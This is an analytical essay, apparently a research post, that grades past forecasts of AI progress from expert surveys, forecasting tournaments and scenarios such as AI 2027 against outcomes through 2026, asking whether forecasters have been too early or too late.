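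| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 5% | 35 years | Met in 2025 |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 30% | 10 years | Met in April 2026 |
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 90% | 4 years | No known case |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players from video of the screen | 70% | 5 years | No known case |
| Beat the best Go players after a human's amount of practice | 10% | 8.5 years | No known case |
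| Total | 4.8 expected | About 6.7 expected | 7 met |

A robot achieved the running task just in time. In April 2026 a humanoid built by Honor, a Chinese smartphone maker, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds (Associated Press, 2026). The human record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. According to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026), the robot found its own way around the course, and a second one under remote control was two minutes faster. The winner's average pace was equivalent to 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than any human has run that distance. The survey asked only whether a laboratory could win a 5 km race against the fastest runners, so the result counts even though the half-marathon was not such a race.

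AI systems achieved seven of the ten tasks. The researchers who gave probabilities expected 4.8, and those who gave years expected about seven. If the tasks were independent, the count would typically vary by about 1.4 either way, so even the gap from 4.8 could be luck.

The forecasts for individual tasks were much worse than the totals. The ten probabilities have a Brier score of 0.38, worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% every time would have scored. The poor score comes mostly from the Putnam contest, where the researchers thought AI success by 2026 was very unlikely, and Angry Birds, where they thought it was almost certain.

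The ten tasks aren't a random sample of the 17. Successes make news, so tasks with a clear status are more likely to be ones that AI has done. The other seven are recognising an object after seeing it once, picking up a new computer game in ten minutes, beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice, folding laundry at a shop employee's speed, building any Lego set, working out the physical laws of a virtual world, and routinely proving publishable theorems. The count for all 17 tasks is between seven and 14, depending on how many of these seven were feasible by mid-2026. The expected number was 7.0 or nearly 11, depending on how the question was asked. Even a count of seven would match the lower forecast, but it would be well short of the higher one.

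### Where the grading depends on judgement

The largest doubt is about what "feasible" means. DeepMind's AlphaStar program reached the top league of StarCraft 2 players in 2019, but it did not reliably beat the very best, and it received data from the game instead of video. DeepMind then moved on to other problems. A leading laboratory with 2026 technology could perhaps reach the StarCraft milestone within a year, and perhaps the Angry Birds one too.

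Counting both games as feasible would bring the total to nine of the ten tasks met, against 4.8 expected, a gap that would be hard to put down to chance. The Brier score would improve to 0.26. The researchers' probabilities were therefore a little too low overall if grading requires a public demonstration, and much too low if it applies the survey's own definition generously.

Graders also disagree about tasks that laboratories did attempt. *Forecasting AI Progress* counts the Atari milestone as met in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 program beat the human benchmark, but Asterisk listed it as unmet in 2023. Asterisk's own lists also conflict on speech transcription, which one marks as reached in 2022 and two others mark as not reached.

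The laundry milestone is hard to judge for a different reason. Several companies had shown robots folding clothes by 2025, but generally more slowly than a person. The survey's definition includes both the quality and the speed of a typical shop employee, so a video of a robot folding a shirt neatly is not enough to show that the milestone was met.

### How the forecasts moved

Researchers have repeated the survey, so later forecasts can show whether respondents learned from what happened. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a late-2019 round with usable forecasts from 296 people. The forecast dates for 13 of 18 milestones had moved earlier since 2016. The date for AI writing a best-selling novel moved about 25 years earlier, to 2034. Expectations probably shifted more than these dates show, because the 2019 survey asked when a milestone would be achieved and made public, which is a stricter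 standard than the feasibility the 2016 survey asked about.

The median date for human-level AI hardly moved in the same period, from 2058 to 2060, although the definition had become slightly easier. Among 49 people who answered both surveys, it moved from 2062 to 2076, a change that could be chance in so small a group. Researchers had become more impressed by progress on particular tasks but did not expect human-level AI any sooner. Some of their forecasts for particular tasks were still too late. Five or six months before DeepMind announced Agent57, their median date for the Atari milestone was 2024.

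The 2022 survey, which repeated the 2016 questions in the summer shortly before ChatGPT came out, did worse. Asterisk calculated that the typical task's date had moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. That is halfway between keeping the original date and predicting that the task was still as many years away as before, which would have moved the date six years later.

Some of the 2022 forecasts were for tasks that AI had arguably already done. The researchers surveyed gave a median of 2027 for poker, which the Pluribus program had mastered in 2019. They gave 2025 for grouping unfamiliar images and for writing simple Python programs, both of which Asterisk dates to 2021. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about a finished task, and so imagined something harder than the question described. That would not explain the median forecasts of four to ten years for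 five tasks that, in Asterisk's judgement, ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey.

By Asterisk's count, nine of the 2022 milestones had come early by 2023 and none had come late. Because of censoring, this count alone is not evidence of bias. But the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If each of the 32 tasks had a 10% chance of arriving that early, we would expect about three to do so. The 2022 forecasts seem to have been too late, even allowing for generous grading.

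*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the next survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in October 2023. In the year between surveys, forecast dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for the other 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. Forecasts of human-level AI moved earlier by much more.

| Survey | 10% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance of the same | 50% chance that machines can do every job |
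|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The researchers' median date for machines doing every task has moved 14 years earlier since 2016, nearly all of it in the year after ChatGPT, whereas Good had to keep postponing his date in the 1960s. The researchers' date for a 10% chance moved later, from 2025 to 2027, because the machines that some people had thought possible by 2025 did not appear. The form of the question affected the answers as much as ever. In 2023, researchers asked for years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

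Early in 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports more recent forecasts from a smaller panel of experts on narrower questions, including scores on a benchmark of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to solve 14% of the problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one quarter's set. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the experts had apparently expected a score of 33% to take about five years, much longer than it took.

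### Mathematics

The largest errors in these surveys concern mathematics. In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast was that AI would take 33.8 years, until early 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for North American undergraduates. The 2019 survey brought the date about 29 years closer. In November 2025, 24 years before the date forecast in 2016, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human scored 90.

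The 2023 survey added a harder question about when an AI, given a list of long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, would solve one "without more input from humans". In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The combined forecast was 27 years, or 2050, the longest wait for any of the survey's 39 tasks.

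AI solved several long-standing problems in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, followed in November and was also found with AI.

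If we take the Riemann hypothesis as the milestone, it took three years instead of the forecast 27. In the lognormal model with σ = 1, an unbiased forecast would be this much too late less than 2% of the time. The result should count even though people chose the problem and checked the proof, because the question allowed people to supply a list of problems, and checking a finished proof does not help to find it. Requiring a system to work entirely alone might move the date a little, but hardly by decades.

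The survey's other question about mathematical research is harder to grade. Respondents forecast when AI would "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems worthy of today's top journals, including coming up with the theorems. The forecast was late 2059 in the 2016 survey and 2045 in the 2023 one. By October 2026 OpenAI was releasing AI-generated results by the hundred, so the "routinely" condition is mostly met. But the best-known proofs answered questions that people had posed, so a strict grader might not count this milestone yet.

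Not every expert thought such results were far off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 panel that estimated the probability that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The most confident quarter of the panel put the chance at 81% or more, and the least confident quarter at 30% or less. The panelists had seen AI win medals at school mathematics competitions, which the 2023 respondents had not, but they still disagreed widely about a result that was about a year away.

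The researchers surveyed in 2016 may have ranked the tasks partly by how hard people find them. Few people can do well in the Putnam, whereas children play Angry Birds. But a computer can check a formal proof or a final answer, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems and learn from each result. The richest laboratories also took more interest in mathematics than in Angry Birds.

### Whether "about right" still holds

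The 2023 verdict still holds for the number of tasks from the 2016 survey that have become feasible. Among the language and coding tasks, a reasonable grader would count at least seven as feasible by mid-2026: school essays, simple Python programs, translation, speech transcription and the three kinds of question answering. With the seven in the table, that makes at least 14 of the 32. The researchers who gave probabilities expected 12.9, and those who gave years expected about 18.5. Fourteen is slightly above the first figure and below the second, but the tasks with an unclear status could raise the count close to the second figure or past it.

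The verdict does not apply to the 2022 survey, whose respondents expected many language tasks to become feasible years later than they did, or to the 2016 survey's most distant forecasts. Among the 2016 respondents who gave years, the median wait was more than ten years for only four of the 32 tasks: the Putnam math competition, publishable theorems, a best-selling novel, and deciphering a new language from a single translated document. Based on the survey's probabilities for 2026, the expected number of these four tasks feasible by then was 0.3. The Putnam clearly was feasible, and the theorems arguably were too. One or two surprises among four tasks are limited evidence, especially since the two mathematical tasks have a common cause. But forecasts of human-level AI also look decades ahead, and a good record on ten-year questions is little reason to trust them.

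## What forecasting tournaments show about the direction of error

In surveys, AI researchers mostly predict when milestones will arrive, and many of the dates they give are decades away. In tournaments, forecasters more often predict a number on a fixed date, such as the best score on a benchmark next June. Censoring is a much smaller problem there, because the forecast can be checked on that date however much AI has progressed. A score above the median forecast means AI reached the forecast level early, and a score below it means AI is late in reaching it.

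### Exam benchmarks from 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025, with $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested whether programs could recognise actions in short videos and classify images that someone had altered to fool them.

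The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found these forecasts surprisingly bold and was not sure that his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022. The forecasts implied that score in about May 2025, so Minerva reached it almost three years early, after about a quarter of the forecast wait. In the lognormal model with σ = 1, a milestone with an unbiased forecast would arrive within that fraction of the forecast wait about 8% of the time.

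Google published the result on 30 June, the day the contest measured the 2022 scores. The previous record was about 7%, so if the contest had measured the scores a day earlier, the mathematics forecast would have been slightly too high instead of far too low. The exact date mattered less a year later, when the best score was 69.6% and the original forecast was 21%.

Accuracy on MMLU also exceeded the 2022 forecast, reaching about 68% rather than the predicted 57%. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on the video benchmark and somewhat slower on the altered images.

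Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which made some of them look more confident than they were. But this can't explain the error on MATH. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit, and they gave only about a one in four chance that the best score would be above 50.3% even by 2026.

In July 2022, having just seen how wrong his earlier expectations were, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. He slightly overestimated the MATH score, which came in at the 41st percentile of his range, and slightly underestimated the MMLU score, which came in at the 66th. Both forecasts were good, but two is a small sample. He had also listed ways MATH scores might improve and expected only some of them to work, but most did. Metaculus users did about as well as he did. Hypermind's forecasters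 were again far too low on MMLU, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods should already beat their median.

### AI and climate technology

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The tournament had 172 questions on many subjects, and 38 of them had known answers by mid-2025. Four of those 38 were about AI's performance on tests. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and the experts had given them a 24.6% chance. The superforecasters also expected far too little spending on AI.

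Their largest error was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. But participants had forecast the year of AI's first gold medal, so this question had an answer by mid-2025 only because the medal came early. The forecasts for MATH and MMLU were also too low, and those questions had a fixed date in 2024, so they would have had an answer whether progress was fast or slow.

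The same tournament produced large errors in the opposite direction. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

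The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts may therefore have done better on AI because they expected technology in general to advance quickly, and not only because of their knowledge of AI.

Some of the superforecasters' error came from out-of-date information. Before the participants discussed their answers, the superforecasters gave a 95% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%, even though Minerva had reached 50.3% at about the time they answered. During the discussion, one participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The superforecasters then raised their forecasts, but their final forecasts were still too low.

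Many of the tournament's AI questions remain open. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

### Comparison with trend extrapolation

The Institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

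This is a poor result for the forecasters, but it doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted AI well. The 38 questions included many unlikely events that did not happen and many quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

Extrapolation would probably have failed for MATH. In August 2021 the benchmark was only a few months old, and researchers had tried very few models on it, so there was hardly a trend to extend. Comparing it with other new benchmarks would have been more useful. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication. This didn't mean that MATH scores would rise as quickly, but it was a reason to give a high MATH score in 2022 more than a tiny chance.

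Extrapolating from a trend can also underestimate progress when it speeds up. In March 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd published projections of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) that these projections were too low.

### Opposite errors in the Metaculus tournament

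In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament with 111 questions about AI progress, to be resolved between six months and more than six years later. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. The outcomes fell evenly across the forecasters' ranges, but only because forecasts that were too low for benchmarks offset forecasts that were too high for computing power and the number of research papers.

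Forecasters also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' share of the stock market, but this error could be due to chance. In a regression, each of the other three kinds of question differed from benchmark questions at the 1% significance level. The questions were grouped by subject, not by trying many groupings until one showed a bias.

When the forecasters expected too much, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile of their range more than half the time. If they had been calibrated, this would have happened in only a fifth of such cases. Their ranges were evidently too narrow as well as off-centre.

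The analyst who graded the forecasts, speaking personally rather than for Open Philanthropy, doubts that the errors in opposite directions mean AI advanced faster in the laboratory than in the world. The number of new papers in a six-month period, for example, depends on conference deadlines. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it.

The pattern may not hold for earlier forecasts either. Forecasters in a smaller Metaculus tournament in late 2019 and early 2020 showed no bias on its 34 resolved questions. They included specialists in AI safety. An analysis of 64 AI questions in July 2021 found weak signs that forecasters had expected progress too soon.

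### Forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, recruited respondents for its survey about 2025 mainly from its own followers. Of the 421 people who answered, 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, which is decades earlier than the typical researcher predicted in the large expert surveys.

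Five questions were about benchmarks. One way to compare them is to divide the actual gain during the year by the gain the median respondent expected.

- On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the ratio was 1.0.
- On RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine-learning research tasks, it was 1.1.
- On OSWorld, which tests simple jobs on a computer, it was 1.4.
- On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, it was 1.7.
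- On SWE-bench Verified, the software engineering test, it was 0.6.

A ratio above 1 means faster progress than forecast, and the forecast for the typical benchmark was very close. Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the error on Cybench. Some respondents stressed how hard the problems were instead of extending the trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a test of hacking, which is a judgment about publicity rather than about what AI can do.

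On SWE-bench Verified, respondents knew that companies were working hard to raise the score and that benchmark scores often climb quickly to near the maximum. They expected a best score of 88%, but the actual best was 80.9%.

The survey's largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a median forecast of $16 billion. Part of the error came from the questionnaire's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. In proportional terms, the old figure therefore accounts for about half of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth.

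Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. People who follow AI closely seem to have overestimated how much everyone else would worry about it.

Four questions concerned the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. One could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped its category, persuasion, during the year. For the other three, respondents gave a 60% chance that the level would rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. If the three were independent, these forecasts implied a 12% chance of that happening, so the result is only mildly surprising. It also depended on how OpenAI graded its own models.

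### A scenario that ran late

Not all recent forecasts have been too slow. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario also included many numerical predictions for earlier months, which the group has since graded.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a milestone predicted for a year after publication would arrive after about 18 months. The 65% figure averages the predictions by category, which AI Futures Project preferred because seven of the 15 were about computing power. A simple mean gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

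The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion in June, but this happened in October. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. The forecasters also marked themselves down on how much AI speeds up software research. According to a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the initial speed-up, rather than because the speed-up had grown too slowly.

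By August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated the pace at 70–90%. Its worst numerical error was again about public attention to AI. Its prediction that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026 had apparently failed too.

An outside scorecard gives results broadly similar to the forecasters' own grading, which can be too generous. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) lists 53 predictions. By April 2026, 27 had come true or were at least on schedule, four were behind, and it was too early to judge the other 22.

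The scenario was also faster than some of its authors' median forecasts. One of them, Eli Lifland, thought at the time that an AI able to replace the best programmers was as likely to arrive after 2030 as before it. Events could therefore happen later than in the scenario but still earlier than those medians. Another group, FutureSearch (2026), had studied the authors' models in 2025 and predicted slower progress because of companies' commercial incentives, government intervention and bottlenecks in research. A year later, one of its forecasters described many of the scenario's specific predictions as "scarily close" to reality.

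### Forecasts due in 2026

The AI Digest survey's successor for 2026 opened in January with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and AI's effect on programmers' speed, but it can't be graded until the year is over. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys that already have some results. They cover 339 experts from industry, universities and elsewhere, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

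In August and September 2025, the LEAP panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts among the respondents, only 63 of them computer scientists. The experts gave a 20% chance by 2030, according to Bazir in *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, and a 60% chance by 2040.

OpenAI released a solution to one of these problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which independent mathematicians verified the next day. If the experts' 20% is spread evenly over the years to the end of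 2030, it implies about a 4% chance of any such result by September 2026.

Another question concerned METR's time horizon, this time the length of software task that a model completes 80% of the time. In the spring of 2026 the longest was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The survey opened on 20 April, and on 8 May METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

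Almost all the growth that experts expected in eight months had therefore appeared within three weeks. But Anthropic had announced the model before the survey opened, so some of the surprise came only from the delay in measuring it. The question closes on 31 December, and the record can't fall before then. If the record doubled every six months from May, it would end the year at about 7.5 hours.

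In a survey published in February 2026 (discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. By July, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had matched superforecasters in May on questions about data such as share prices, and that one system now ranked above them on questions from prediction markets.

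Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this. Its *Not So Fast* objects that if an AI relies on market prices, its forecasts will move whenever the market does, even when the market overreacts. In its work for clients, the company has not found language models to be as good as superforecasters, though it calls the sample small. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but an AI can indeed take a shortcut by copying market prices. The milestone came about two years earlier than forecast if the Institute is right, and otherwise the forecast date has not yet arrived.

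### The errors by kind of quantity

The table gives the superforecasters' figures for the 2022 persuasion tournament. "Early" means the level or event came sooner than forecast, and "late" means it came later or has not come.

| Kind | Contest | What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams and mathematics | Steinhardt | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Early |
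| Exams and mathematics | Steinhardt | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Early |
| Exams and mathematics | Persuasion tournament | MATH score actually reached | 9.3% chance | Happened | Early |
| Exams and mathematics | Persuasion tournament | MMLU score actually reached | 7.2% chance | Happened | Early |
| Exams and mathematics | Persuasion tournament | Score actually reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% chance | Happened | Early |
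| Exams and mathematics | Persuasion tournament | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance | July 2025 | Early |
| Exams and mathematics | AI Digest | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | On time |
| Exams and mathematics | Expert panel | Millennium Prize problem by 2030 | 20% chance | 2026 | Early |
| Vision | Steinhardt | Actions in videos, June 2022 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Early |
| Vision | Steinhardt | Altered images, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Late |
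| Software and computer use | AI Digest | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | On time |
| Software and computer use | AI Digest | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Early |
| Software and computer use | AI Digest | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Early |
| Software and computer use | AI Digest | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Late |
| Software and computer use | *AI 2027* | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Late |
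| Software and computer use | Expert panel | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Probably early |
| Many benchmarks | Metaculus | Best scores | Various | Mostly higher | Early |
| Inputs to research | Metaculus | Computing power and paper counts | Various | Mostly lower | Late |
| Money | AI Digest | Revenue of three companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Early |
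| Money | *AI 2027* | OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly early |
| Money | *AI 2027* | OpenAI worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 | Late |
| Public attention | AI Digest | Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Late |
| Climate technology | Persuasion tournament | Cost of green hydrogen, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg | Late |
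| Climate technology | Persuasion tournament | Carbon dioxide removed from air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | Late |

### Which view fits best

A general lateness bias fits the table's rows on climate technology and public attention, but not those on exams and mathematics, where no forecast was too high. The claim that forecasters now underestimate AI fits the exam and mathematics rows very well. It fits the software rows less well, because people who already expected fast progress made forecasts that were about right on average and too high on the best-known benchmark.

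Forecast errors with no consistent direction would explain why the pooled Metaculus results are evenly spread, but not why the results differ between types of question. Such errors are still a reasonable explanation for the results on the AI Digest's five benchmarks, where the ratios fall on both sides of 1.

The view that forecasts of schedules and capabilities err in opposite directions explains more of the table than the other views do. A benchmark record needs only one success among many attempts, while the tonnage of carbon dioxide removed from the air depends on whether companies finish building their plants. There are two exceptions: the score on altered images came later than forecast, although it is also the best of many attempts, and revenue came earlier, although it depends on millions of people using a product.

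An aggressive revenue forecast can still be too high. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that AI revenue would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. A discussion of *How did Leopold do?*, written before April 2026, puts the best figure at $60 billion. At its 2025 growth rate, revenue would reach about $89 billion by the end of June and $100 billion about a month later.

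These contests also barely test half of the view, because hardly any question asked a team when it would finish its own work. The nearest evidence is Todd's comparison of forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public expected too little progress, AI experts came closer but still expected too little, and the leaders of AI companies expected slightly too much. Developments the leaders predicted in six months took six to 18. This pattern resembles that of the students and observers in the planning experiments. The finding that most groups expected too little suits Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, although he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

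### Whether the errors have shrunk

One-year forecasts of benchmark scores were, on average, much more accurate for 2025 than for 2022. For 2022, Steinhardt's forecasters missed the MATH score by 38 percentage points and MMLU by 11. For 2025, the AI Digest's respondents missed FrontierMath by one point, SWE-bench Verified by seven, OSWorld by 13 and Cybench by 20.

This may be because the forecasters were different, not because anyone learned. Hypermind's forecasters were generalists, while the AI Digest's were AI enthusiasts, who might have done just as well in 2022. But the enthusiasts who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than the other enthusiasts, so believing in fast progress is not enough to make someone good at forecasting benchmarks.

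Forecasts from the same people at two dates are better evidence. Steinhardt's forecasts improved after one large error. Superforecasters on the expert panel have revised their views more than the experts. In 2025 and again in 2026, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20. The median superforecaster now expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts.

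Forecasters can revise a forecast in the right direction but not by enough. The panel's forecasts for the time horizon and the Millennium Prize problems, made in 2025 and 2026 after several years of similar surprises, also look much too slow. So does its forecast for hard programming problems, on which a model reached the score expected for 2030 soon after the survey closed. Forecasts have clearly improved only for scores a year ahead on established benchmarks, and only among people who follow those benchmarks closely.

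### How many independent surprises there were

The table has eleven clear early arrivals in AI test results and mathematics, counting the Metaculus benchmarks as one, but they have far fewer than eleven causes. This greatly affects how unlikely the results were as a group. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave four test results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product of these, about one in 32,000. If they all depended on the same advance in language models, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four. The actual chance is between these two figures, probably much nearer to 2.3%.

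The technical surprises can reasonably be grouped under two main causes. Larger language models that wrote out their working explain the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY up to 2024. Reasoning models, which companies train by rewarding correct answers, explain most of the later results, including those on the olympiad, Cybench and the Millennium Prize problems. The two causes are not fully separate, because reasoning models grew out of the earlier language models. Revenue is a third surprise with its own cause, customer demand, though better models helped create that demand.

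The forecasters overlap too. Lifland entered Steinhardt's contest and helped write *AI 2027*, and at least one other person took part in both that contest and the 2022 tournament. Participants read each other's reasoning and the results of earlier contests, so a mistaken assumption could spread from one contest to the next.

There were about three independent early surprises. If early and late arrivals were equally likely, three milestones would all arrive early one time in eight, and here another milestone, robustness to altered images, arrived late. The size of the errors is stronger evidence than their number, because forecasters had given several of these outcomes less than a 10% chance. But that could mean that their ranges were too narrow or that their medians were too late.
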